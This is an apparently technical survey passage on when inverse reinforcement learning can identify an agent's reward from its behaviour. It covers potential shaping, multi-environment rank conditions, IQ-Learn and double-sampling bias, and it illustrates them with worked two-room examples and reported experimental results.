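If training succeeds completely, the imitator acts exactly like the expert and the discriminator outputs a probability of one half. Then exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the log of the expert's policy, which is the advantage. Kang points out that an econometrician gets the same information from the choice probabilities. Whether g is the true reward depends entirely on whether f splits into g and h in only one way.

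With deterministic transitions and a true reward R(s), the advantage is R(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Write δ = g − R and Δ = h − V for the errors in the two parts. Equating the score with the advantage gives

[δ(s) − Δ(s)] + γΔ(s') = 0

for every possible transition from s to s'. If one state can lead to both x and y in a single step, the bracket is the same for both transitions, so Δ(x) = Δ(y). We can link every such pair of states. The transition kernel is decomposable if chains of these links connect all the states. Provided that every state is also a possible next state, Δ then equals a single constant c everywhere. The equation gives δ = (1 − γ)c, so g is the true reward plus a constant.

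The two rooms pass this test, since an agent in room 1 can reach either room in one step. A robot that must move to an adjacent chessboard square in every period fails it. The robot can reach only black squares from a white square and only white squares from a black one, so no link joins the two colours. With γ = 0.9, adding 10 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 9 on every black one changes none of the robot's choices. But if someone later lets the robot stand still, these changes could make it stay on a white square to collect the extra 10 in every period. If the robot could have stood still from the start, each square would have led to both itself and its neighbours, which would have linked the two colours and removed the ambiguity.

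States that no transition leads to are a smaller exception. The agent can only start in such a state, and it receives the same reward there whatever it does, so its behaviour can't reveal that reward.

### Why random transitions break the argument

With random transitions, the discriminator's score may not be able to match the advantage, because h(s') depends on where the agent lands and the log of the policy doesn't. If the door sticks on some attempts, the score for trying it must be the same whether or not it opens, which requires h(1) = h(2) even if the two rooms have different values. Kang describes a variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) that replaces h(s') with its estimated average over next states, which avoids this conflict.

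That repair doesn't guarantee a unique reward. Suppose there are three rooms, left, middle and right, and the agent has the same two actions in each. One action always leads to the middle room, and the other leads to the left or right room with equal probability. The kernel is decomposable, since every room can lead to every other. But an agent that gets 100 in the left room, 0 in the middle and −100 in the right chooses each action half the time, exactly like an agent with no preferences, because the only action that can reach the left room is equally likely to lead to the right one. If the second action is later changed to lead only to the left room, the two agents will behave very differently.

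Unique recovery needs a stronger condition than transition probabilities that differ between actions. Kang calls this condition completeness, and it holds when the average of Δ over next states can be the same for every action only if Δ is constant.

If g can depend on the action, the argument fails even with deterministic transitions. For any function h at all, the choice

g(s,a) = log π(a|s) + h(s) − γh(s')

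gives the right score, and we are back to one free number per state. An incomplete training run causes yet another problem, since the score then describes the current contest between the two programs and not the expert.

Geng and colleagues consider deterministic transitions and state-only rewards hard to justify in many economic applications. They use the adversarial method only to estimate the policy, and then use an anchor action to find the reward. This allows random transitions and rewards that depend on the action, but it requires an assumption about the anchor that can't be tested from the agent's behaviour.

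### The smallest reward that fits

An observer with no anchor and no reason to assume a state-only reward can still choose one reward from the feasible set, for example the one with the smallest sum of squares. For a softmax policy with known λ, this least-squares reward is unique, because the feasible rewards form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set, and such a set has only one point closest to zero.

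In the soft two-room example, the least-squares rewards are −1.37, −0.16, 1.87 and −0.34, in the order of the table above. Subtracting 0.88 from each brings all four within 0.03 of the true rewards. They also correctly predict that the agent will try a locked door from room 1 about 77% of the time.

The close match is a coincidence. The rule would give the same answer for an agent whose rewards differ by a potential of 2 in room 2, because that agent behaves identically while the door works. But when the door is locked, that agent would try it only about 36% of the time, as in the earlier example.

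Any rule that chooses a reward using only the policy and the environment gives the same answer for all agents that behave alike. If their rewards differ by more than a harmless constant, the rule can be right about at most one of those rewards. It finds the true reward only if that reward has the property the rule uses to choose.

### Rewards that rarely change

One plausible assumption is that the true reward is simple. This assumption is especially useful when the agent acts for a fixed number of periods and its reward may change between periods, because the reward then has a free parameter for every state in every period.

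If the reward never changes, the known end date can resolve much of this ambiguity. The last period of the two-room problem has no future, so a softmax agent's choices in each room reveal the difference between its two rewards there. One period earlier, its choices also depend on the difference between the rooms' last-period soft values. With a reliable door, the choices in these two periods determine all four rewards up to a single constant. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a constant reward over a finite horizon.

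Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption and look for a reward that fits the policy and switches as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each stretch of periods for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. Each stretch reaches at least as far back as the corresponding stretch in any other solution, so no other solution has fewer switches. The algorithm takes polynomial time, although problems of this type are hard in general.

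Their proof relies on the claim that whether a constant reward can explain a stretch doesn't depend on the values that follow the stretch. The printed argument adjusts the reward only in the last period of the stretch, so the reward would no longer be constant. The claim still holds, because applying the same potential shaping in every period of the stretch makes the needed adjustment and keeps the reward constant.

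The algorithm was tested on a 5-by-5 grid over 50 periods, with ten random rewards that each switched five times. Given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories, it found the correct switch times in every case. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 it found only 1.1. When the data are noisy, favoring rewards with few switches will miss real changes.

Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that change continually but are always a mixture of a few unknown features. They put the reward for each period in its own column of a matrix, whose rank is the number of features. Minimising the rank directly is difficult, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

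To test this, they gave an agent two features, being at home and being at water, with weights that drifted over time. They learned the reward on an open grid and used it to predict the agent's behaviour on two altered grids, one with blocked passages and one with squares that are hard to leave. The scores below are log-likelihoods of the true agent's trajectories, so values closer to zero are better.

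| Policy | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Method of Ashwood and colleagues (2022), with drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy method, with one constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one on both grids. On the blocked grid, the two rival methods did worse than copying the old policy. But the experimenters had built the true reward from two features, which is the kind of reward their method is designed to find. The test is therefore evidence that the method can work when its assumption holds, but not that it works otherwise.

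### The average of all the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, assume that the observer knows only the demonstrations and must choose a policy for a new environment. They propose choosing the policy with the best average performance over the feasible rewards. Because expected return is linear in the reward, this is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid. An arbitrary feasible reward, by contrast, works only if it happens to be a good one. A policy that guards against the worst feasible reward can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute.

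The feasible set is unbounded, so the average over it depends on how we bound it. Requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1 treats policies unequally. In the two rooms with a reliable door and γ = 0.9, staying put in both rooms is optimal for only about 3% of the rewards in that range, although it is one of four deterministic policies. The rewards in the two rooms usually differ by enough to make moving worthwhile. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the values and advantages, and prove that every deterministic policy is then optimal for an equal share of the rewards. They prove a similar result for softmax policies that give every action at least a minimum probability.

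These limits make the centroid easy to compute. The rewards that fit a softmax policy differ only in their soft values V(s). Each V(s) is spread evenly between −C and C for some limit C, so it averages to zero and the centroid is λ log π(a|s). For a deterministic policy, the advantage of the chosen action is always zero, and the advantage of every other action is spread evenly between some negative limit and zero. After rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in every state the expert visits.

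These are the rewards that copy the policy, described earlier as the simplest ones that fit. Averaging is a reason to choose them when nothing else is known, but not evidence that the expert has them. Planning with the centroid in the original environment still gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward if the assumed model of the expert's behaviour is correct.

In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli have an expert move right for a few steps on a 10-by-10 grid and then stop. They then reverse the controls, so the action that moved the agent right now moves it left. The centroid policy still largely repeats the expert's original actions. This is right if the expert valued the actions themselves, but it moves the agent in the wrong direction if the expert wanted to reach a square on the right.

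## Identifying the reward from several environments

A softmax policy leaves one number per state free. An observer can settle it by assuming an anchor action, or can collect more evidence about it by watching the same agent in a second environment. Each environment has its own value function, but the same reward has to fit both environments.

### The value-distinguishing condition

Suppose we know an agent's softmax policies, π₁ and π₂, in two environments with the same states and actions. The discount factors are γ₁ and γ₂, the soft values are V and W, and E₁ and E₂ average over next states. The reward then has two expressions:

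R(s,a) = V(s) − γ₁ E₁[V(s')] + λ log π₁(a|s)

R(s,a) = W(s) − γ₂ E₂[W(s')] + λ log π₂(a|s)

Setting the two environments' expressions for the reward equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is 1,000 equations for 200 unknown values.

If two pairs of value functions solve these equations, let Φ be the difference between the two versions of V, and Ψ the difference between the two versions of W. The policy terms cancel, leaving

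Φ(s) − γ₁ E₁[Φ(s')] = Ψ(s) − γ₂ E₂[Ψ(s')] for every s and a

Each side of the equation is a potential shaping term. Under this interpretation, given in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward stays ambiguous if a potential Φ in the first environment and a potential Ψ in the second change it in the same way. A constant potential Φ = c always has such a match, Ψ = (1 − γ₁)c/(1 − γ₂). Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if, in every solution of the equation, at least one of Φ and Ψ is constant.

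Their Theorem 2 states that, for such a pair, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is identified up to an additive constant. This is because any two rewards that fit both policies differ by the shaping term above, which is (1 − γ₁)c everywhere if Φ is a constant c. The same argument works if Ψ is constant.

The condition is also necessary. If non-constant Φ and Ψ solve the equation, adding their common shaping term to the true reward gives another reward that fits both policies. The two rewards differ by more than a constant, because only a constant potential produces a constant shaping term when γ is below 1.

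### Two agents with different patience

In the two rooms, let one agent have γ = 0.9 and another γ = 0.5, with the same rewards and a door that always works. The four equations are

Room 1, stay: 0.1Φ(1) = 0.5Ψ(1)

Room 1, move: Φ(1) − 0.9Φ(2) = Ψ(1) − 0.5Ψ(2)

Room 2, stay: 0.1Φ(2) = 0.5Ψ(2)

Room 2, move: Φ(2) − 0.9Φ(1) = Ψ(2) − 0.5Ψ(1)

The two equations for staying give Ψ = 0.2Φ. Substituting this into the second equation gives 0.8Φ(1) = 0.8Φ(2), so the potential is the same in both rooms and the reward is identified up to a constant.

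We can carry out the recovery on the soft example with λ = 1. The patient agent leaves room 1 on 95.3% of its visits and stays in room 2 on 98.2%. The impatient one does so on 90.0% and 96.1%. Let D be the patient agent's value gap, V(2) − V(1), and D' the impatient agent's gap. The log-odds of leaving room 1 are R(1,move) − R(1,stay) plus the discounted gap. They are 3 for the patient agent and 2.195 for the impatient one, so

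0.9D − 0.5D' = 0.805

The reward for staying in a room is (1 − γ) times its value plus log π(stay|s). The difference between the two staying rewards is therefore 0.1D + 3.030 according to the patient agent's behaviour and 0.5D' + 2.260 according to the impatient agent's, so

0.5D' − 0.1D = 0.770

Adding the two equations gives 0.8D = 1.575, so D is about 1.97, which matches the difference between the true soft values, 8.05 and 10.02. D then determines all four rewards up to a constant.

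A change of discount doesn't always help. If the transition kernel stays the same, we can write u = γ₁Φ − γ₂Ψ and rearrange the shaping equation to

Φ(s) − Ψ(s) = E[u(s')|s,a]

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of u over next states must be the same for every action. Any u with this property gives a solution, so two discount factors identify the reward exactly when only constant functions have the property. Rolland and colleagues prove this as a rank condition in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and note that it is the same condition under which one agent's policy identifies a state-only reward. The chessboard robot from the previous section doesn't meet the condition, because a bonus for white squares never affects its choices, whatever its discount factor.

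For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards, Cao and colleagues conclude that two different discount factors are always enough to identify the reward. This holds only if the action shifts the average next state. If the action changed only the amount of noise, no discount factor would reveal the part of the reward that is linear in the state.

They also tested the method with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards and transitions. Starting from six random guesses, they fitted a reward to the exact policy for γ = 0.95. Each fit reproduced the policy almost perfectly but recovered the wrong reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the fits consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

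### The locked door as a second environment

Now keep γ at 0.9 and let the second environment be the rooms with the door locked. In room 1, staying and trying the door both leave the agent where it is, so the two equations for that room are

Stay: 0.1Φ(1) = 0.1Ψ(1)

Move: Φ(1) − 0.9Φ(2) = 0.1Ψ(1)

Together they give Φ(1) = Φ(2). The observer only needs to watch the locked-in agent in room 1. It tries the door about 77% of the time, or log-odds of 1.227. Future value doesn't affect this choice, so 1.227 is the difference between the two immediate rewards. The log-odds were 3 when the door worked, so the discounted value gap is 3 − 1.227 = 1.773, and D is again 1.97.

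More generally, if the discount factor is unchanged and one action has the same effects in both environments, the equations for that action imply Φ = Ψ. The reward is then identified if and only if constant functions are the only functions whose average over next states is the same in both environments for every state and action.

### Checking the condition, and what can defeat it

Rolland and colleagues show that the value-distinguishing condition can be checked by computing the rank of a matrix. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The combined matrix has 2|S| columns, and the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held on a 100-square grid, both when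 the two agents faced different amounts of random movement and when they had different discount factors.

Many realistic problems fail the test no matter how many agents we observe. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. The agent then receives any reward for sunshine regardless of what it does, so its behaviour can't reveal that reward. This ambiguity doesn't harm predictions as long as the agent still can't influence the weather.

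Predicting the right policy in a third environment requires a weaker condition than identifying the reward. A reward recovered from two environments is enough if every reward change that is a potential shaping in both of them is also one in the third. Rolland and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary, and test it on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The behaviour of four experts, each facing a different wind distribution, never identified the reward, but it was enough to train an optimal agent for other wind distributions. Adding more experts did not improve the results.

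Their second test models a firm that chooses how much to invest as its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. The productivity fluctuations explain only a small part of this shortfall, since 20 productivity levels leave at most 19 extra numbers free. Depreciation also contributes, because capital depreciates the same way in both environments, so a potential that depends only on capital has identical effects in both. The recovered rewards correctly predicted behaviour at a third level of volatility, but they might not if depreciation changed. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment identified it exactly, with no free constant.

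### When the policies are only approximately known

With finite data, the observer has only estimates of the two policies, and solving the linear equations can magnify their errors. The amount depends on the singular values of the combined matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions. A small singular value means that a large change in the value functions barely changes behaviour, so a small error in measured behaviour can cause a large error in the values. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the free constant, so Cao and colleagues recommend using the ratio of the largest to the second smallest. A low ratio means that the solution is stable.

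The following table compares four possible second environments for the two rooms. The first environment always has γ = 0.9 and a working door. The angle in the last column is another measure, explained below.

| Second environment | Ratio of singular values | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.5 | 7.5 | 15° |
| Door locked on both sides | 20 | 42° |
| γ = 0.89 | 360 | 0.3° |
| Door sticks one time in a hundred | 4,000 | 0.03° |

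All four identify the reward in principle. In the last one, the agent stays in room 1 on 4.75% of its visits, compared with 4.74% when the door always works. If the observer measures 4.80% instead of 4.75% and measures everything else exactly, solving the equations by least squares gives a value gap of more than 12, although the true gap is 1.97. With the locked door, an error of the same relative size changes the estimated gap by less than 0.01.

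Even a tiny error in the estimated transition matrices can raise the rank and make the condition appear to hold when it does not. Rolland and colleagues show that if every estimated matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the condition holds for the true matrices whenever the second-smallest singular value computed from the estimates exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. In the two rooms, ε can be as large as about 0.05 for the locked door, but only about 0.0004 for the door that sticks one time in a hundred.

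*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of a more extreme failure. An agent receives a reward of 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is small. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But when β is tiny, the agent has almost no control in either environment and acts nearly at random. This behavior is also almost optimal for the opposite reward, which is −1 in the good state.

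Now put the agent in an environment where the good state is permanent and an agent in the bad state can stay or leave. Training on the opposite reward produces an agent that leaves only about 4% of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, its loss is 4.81 out of an optimal value of about 16.2. (The printed formula instead lets the agent leave the good state, which would make the loss about 1.1.)

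Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with the principal angles between the two environments' subspaces of shaping terms. These angles measure how far apart the subspaces are. Both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the first angle is always zero. The second angle, shown in the table, is zero if the subspaces also share a non-constant shaping term. The two measures can rank environments in different orders because the angles don't depend on the size of the shaping terms.

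They prove that if two experts' environments are different enough in this sense, a reward for which both experts are nearly optimal also gives nearly optimal behaviour under any other transition kernel. One expert is enough for small changes to the kernel. These guarantees allow for finite samples because they apply to rewards that explain the data only approximately. The guarantees also require the agent to have a minimum chance of visiting each state.

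### A fixed number of periods

An agent with a known end date can provide the second environment by itself if its reward never changes. In the earlier two-room example, its choices in the last two periods are enough.

Kim and colleagues analysed this case in 2021, in *Reward identification in inverse reinforcement learning*, for deterministic transitions and no final payment. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and any known final payment g. Let v be the soft value in the last period in which the agent acts. The policy in that period gives

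R(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γ E[g(s')]

so only v is unknown. Working backwards, the soft Bellman equation expresses the value at the start as a known number plus a weighted sum of the entries of v. The weight on a state is the expected discounted time that the agent spends there. The equation holds for every action, including those the agent rarely takes, so each possible sequence of actions gives a different weighted sum with the same starting value.

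Two conditions together identify the reward up to a constant. Full access means that an agent acting at random could be in any state when it takes its last action. Full action rank means that the weights from all the action sequences contain |S| linearly independent vectors. If full access holds but full action rank doesn't, the reward is not identified.

In the two-room example, an agent that starts in room 1 with two periods can stay, which gives the weights (1.9, 0), or move, which gives (1, 0.9). These vectors are linearly independent, and the agent could be in either room when it takes its last action, so both conditions hold. The chessboard robot fails both conditions because the colour of its square in any period is fixed from the start.

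Cao and colleagues also derive how long a horizon is sufficient. With deterministic transitions, if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, d + 1 periods are enough. If it can't stay but can return to the start by two routes whose lengths have no common factor, the product of those lengths plus d is enough. In their example, A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads to A. The return routes have lengths 2 and 3, and d is 1, so the formula gives seven periods. A shorter horizon is sometimes sufficient. In this example, five periods give three independent vectors when there is no discounting.

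### Choosing which environments to observe

So far the observer has used whatever environments were available. Amin and Singh (2016), and later Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), let the experimenter design them. Their agents simply maximise a reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues say this approach recovers the reward up to a shift and a scaling. Rolland and colleagues mention only the shift, but the scale also stays unknown without an entropy bonus.

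Well-designed choices can reveal a lot about an agent's rewards even if the agent never randomises. Suppose room A has a reward of 0, room C has a reward of 1, and room B has an unknown reward between 0 and 1. The experimenter offers the agent either a permanent place in B or a lottery that puts it in C with probability p and in A otherwise. The agent takes the lottery if p is above B's reward and refuses if p is below it. The experimenter can locate B's reward to within a thousandth in ten choices by setting p to the midpoint of the remaining range each time.

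A laboratory often cannot design environments from scratch, but it may be able to choose them from a list. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this choice for entropy-regularised experts and rewards built from known features. Their method first cycles through every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that the data do not yet determine.

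They prove that after this warm-up, the worst loss over the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the environments can reveal together, not on how many environments are listed. An environment outside the list may have an additional error that no amount of data removes, because its best policy can depend on a part of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

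In one test, each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The test used two such sets. In the first, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the second some were nearly redundant and others isolated. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen environments.

| How the data were collected and used | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
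| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, reward inferred | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, behaviour copied | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In both sets, a reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a copy of the expert's behaviour. Actively choosing environments helped most when some differed much more than others. The warm-up, which the proof requires, slightly worsened the results.

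Villin and colleagues also tried 100 mazes with randomly placed walls and three goals. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than any other. As with the locked door, the observer learns about immediate rewards because the agent is confined. All these experiments used small environments and simulated experts that fit the assumed model exactly.

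### Other players as part of the environment

In a two-player game, each player's strategy is part of the other's environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds with a softmax policy. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward so it can choose a better strategy.

Suppose a ranger patrols the north of a park half the time and the south the other half, and a poacher chooses to hunt in each area equally often. The poacher might receive a reward of 2 in an unguarded area and −2 in a guarded one, which average to zero on both sides, or might receive zero everywhere regardless of the ranger. If the ranger moves permanently to the north, a poacher with the first reward goes south about 98% of the time (with λ = 1), while one with the second still chooses at random. Behavior under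 the original patrol cannot distinguish the two rewards, because the poacher's choices depend only on rewards averaged over the ranger's positions. This is the same kind of ambiguity as next-state redistribution.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no algorithm that observes the follower's response to only one leader strategy, whichever strategy that is, can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will be below a certain positive amount, even with unlimited observations. Their algorithm instead varies the leader's strategy, choosing strategies for what they reveal about the follower's reward. The leader's loss then shrinks roughly as d/√K after K interactions, where d is the number of reward features. They show that no method can beat a rate of √(d/K) in the hardest games, so the dependence on K is essentially the best possible.

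### Is it really the same reward?

All these results assume that the agent's reward stays the same when the environment changes. The reward may change if, for example, a locked door is tiring to push or the agent dislikes being shut in. If locking the door lowers the reward for trying it by 1, the agent tries it about 56% of the time instead of 77%. An observer who watches only room 1 and assumes that the reward is unchanged will calculate a value gap of 3.08 instead of 1.97, and cannot detect the mistake from the data.

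Observing both rooms can reveal that the two environments have different rewards. If the reward is the same, locking the door must lower the log-odds of going to or staying in room 2 by the same amount in each room. With the extra penalty in both rooms, the log-odds fall by 2.77 in room 1 but only 0.77 in room 2, so no single reward fits both environments. This is the case in Theorem 2 where no consistent reward exists.

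Such a check misses some changes in the reward. When the value-distinguishing condition holds, the two policies are inconsistent only if the change can't be written as a shaping term for the first environment plus one for the second. Those sums form a space of 2|S| − 1 dimensions, while the space of all possible changes has |S||A|. In the two rooms, these dimensions are 3 and 4, so the data provide only one independent check. With 10 states and 5 actions, they are 19 and 50, which leaves 31 checks.

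The assumption is hardest to defend when the two environments belong to different people. The argument from two discount factors requires two people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience, and an observer who knows how patient each of them is. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent adapt as its environment changes over time, which they consider especially relevant to economics and finance. This avoids comparing people, but the agent's tastes can change over the same period. The environment also has to vary enough to identify the reward, and the Danish car tax described earlier hardly varied.

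Even if the reward is constant, the model of behaviour may be wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that most methods assume a constant discount factor, while people seem to discount the future hyperbolically. They add that no simple model will describe human choices exactly. An observer who compares two environments under the wrong model may attribute the model's errors to the reward. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold when the expert deviates from the assumed model, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

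## Algorithms that learn a Q-function and compute the reward from it

The oldest way to estimate a reward from behaviour is to guess a reward, solve the decision problem for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the data and adjust the guess. John Rust used such a method in 1987 to study when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. It is slow because every guess requires solving the problem again. The algorithms below search over Q-functions instead. A Q-function gives a policy through the softmax formula and a reward through the inverse Bellman map, so these algorithms don't have to solve a decision problem for each guess.

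However, behaviour determines only the differences between Q-values in the same state. The algorithm must determine V(s) in some other way, and the inverse Bellman mapping uses that value to compute the reward. To know which reward in the feasible set an algorithm returns, we need to know what determines V.

### Two early methods

Klein and colleagues (2013), in *A Cascaded Supervised Learning Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of states, expert actions and next states. They train a classifier that gives each action a score q(s,a) and predicts the action with the highest score. They treat the scores as Q-values, compute q(s,a) − γ max q(s',a') for each recorded transition, and regress these numbers on (s,a) to get a reward function. Expert data contain little information about the actions the expert avoids, so a heuristic gives those actions a low reward. They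 tested the method on driving an underpowered car up a hill and driving on a simulated motorway, and reported that it compared well with other methods of the time.

If the classifier ranks the expert's action first in every state, the expert's policy is optimal for the reward computed from the scores. But adding the same number to every score in one state would change the reward by a potential shaping term without changing the classifier's predictions. Factors unrelated to the expert's reward determine these offsets during training.

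*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit et al., 2020) introduced inverse action-value iteration, which assumes that the expert applies the softmax formula to the ordinary optimal Q-function. In each state, the choice frequencies and the current values of the next states determine the difference between each action's reward and the average reward of the other actions. The algorithm solves the resulting equations state by state and repeats until the values converge. On a grid of coloured objects, the algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than maximum entropy methods that solve a decision problem in an inner loop.

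With n actions, only n − 1 of the equations in a state are independent. The smallest least-squares solution makes the rewards in each state sum to zero, which sets V. For an agent whose choices follow the four target Q-values from the two rooms, the method returns −1.28 and 1.28 in room 1 and 1.78 and −1.78 in room 2. The true rewards, in the same order, are −2.2, −1, 1 and −1.2. The method recovers the true rewards only if they also sum to zero in every state.

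### IQ-Learn

Earlier imitation methods often set up a contest in which one program looks for a reward that scores the expert above every other policy, while another looks for the best policy under that reward. Garg and colleagues replaced the reward in this contest with R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], where V is the soft value. The best policy for R_Q is the softmax policy of Q, so the contest becomes a search for one function. In the version with a squared penalty, IQ-Learn picks the Q that maximises

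E[R_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − (1/4α) E[R_Q(s,a)²]

The first and last averages are over the expert's states and actions, with later periods discounted. The middle one is over starting states s₀. A larger α weakens the penalty.

Kang shows that the first two terms reduce to the average of Q(s,a) − V(s) along the expert's trajectories, because the discounted values of successive states cancel. This is the average log-probability that the softmax policy gives to the expert's actions. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn would therefore just fit a policy by maximum likelihood. Adding any function of the state to Q would leave the score unchanged, so only the penalty determines which of the rewards that fit is selected.

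As the penalty becomes very weak, IQ-Learn returns the feasible reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the expert takes each action in each state. These weights depend on where the demonstrations begin. The table shows the result for the soft two-room agent, with λ = 1, unlimited data and two starting rooms.

| | True reward | IQ-Learn, start in room 1 | IQ-Learn, start in room 2 |
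| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, stay | −2.24 | −2.95 | −3.17 |
| 1, move | −1.02 | −0.41 | −2.04 |
| 2, stay | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 2, move | −1.24 | −3.40 | −2.05 |
| Chance of trying a locked door from room 1 | 77% | 93% | 75% |

The agent has the same reward and policy in both cases, but moving the starting point changes the recovered reward enough to change what it predicts behind a locked door. The expert's average discounted reward is exactly zero in both columns. If it weren't, subtracting that average from every reward would give rewards that fit the policy equally well and have a smaller average square.

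A penalty of ordinary strength also keeps the learned policy from matching the expert exactly. For a given learned policy, the best reward for a state and action is 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E), where ρ and ρ_E are the discounted shares of time that the learner and the expert spend there. This reward would be zero everywhere if the two matched. Other penalties give other formulas, such as the logarithm of ½(1 + ρ_E/ρ). Garg and colleagues compared four penalties on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, using one demonstration. Three performed about equally well even though each implies a different reward, so good performance is weak evidence for any of those rewards.

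IQ-Learn trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate an expert using one demonstration and practice in the environment. The robot scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the next-best method. On Atari games, with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as an earlier Q-learning method, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1.

Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the recovered reward and the true reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Correlation ignores constant offsets and changes of scale, and a high correlation in the original environment doesn't show that the reward will work in another. The recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which Garg and colleagues list as a limitation because it prevents simply reusing the rewards elsewhere.

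### Learning from comparisons

Inverse Preference Learning, the method of Hejna and Sadigh, learns from people's choices between two short segments of behaviour. In the standard model of such choices, the log-odds of preferring one segment equal the difference between the segments' total rewards. Most methods fit a reward to the choices and then train a policy on it. Hejna and Sadigh write each reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s') and fit Q to the choices directly, with a small penalty on squared rewards, while improving the policy on the same stored data. On simulated robot tasks, their method was competitive with more complex ones that train a separate reward model, and it had fewer parameters.

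Comparisons can reveal more about the reward than actions do, because most potential shaping changes a segment's total. But if all the segments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the answers, and the penalty sets that constant. In some environments, the answers leave more of the reward undetermined. For the chessboard robot that must move every period, adding 1 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 1 on black ones has no net effect over any segment with an even number of moves. The penalty would then determine how much of this pattern to include, and people's answers could not correct it.

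### The double-sampling problem

Several of these methods need to know how badly a Q-function violates the Bellman equation. The Bellman error B(s,a) is the average over next states of

X = R(s,a) + γV(s') − Q(s,a)

A log of behaviour usually contains only one next state for each occasion, so it is tempting to square X for every recorded transition and minimise the total. But the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, and V(s') is the only part of X that varies once s and a are given. Therefore

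E[X²] = B(s,a)² + γ² Var[V(s')]

The variance doesn't shrink as the data grow, and it depends on the Q-function being fitted. An algorithm can reduce the total by giving the possible next states more similar values than they really have.

A small gamble shows the size of the effect. An agent in state A has one action, which leads to B or C with equal probability. B pays 1, C charges 1, and then the episode ends. The true values are 0, 1 and −1. By symmetry, the fitted values are 0, b and −b, and with γ = 0.9 the average squared error per episode is

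0.81b² + (b − 1)²

This is smallest at b = 1/1.81, or about 0.55. Even with unlimited data, the fitted values of B and C would be little more than half their true size.

Sampling two independent next states from the same s and a would remove the bias, because the product of the two errors averages to B². We could do this with a simulator that we can reset, but not with a log of past behaviour. Kang calls the extra variance the double-sampling bias, and it is zero when transitions are deterministic.

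The final step of the pattern, computing a reward from a finished Q-function, doesn't have this problem. Suppose Q is fixed and we regress Q(s,a) − γV(s') on (s,a). For a candidate reward G, the average squared error is

(G(s,a) − R(s,a))² + γ² Var[V(s')]

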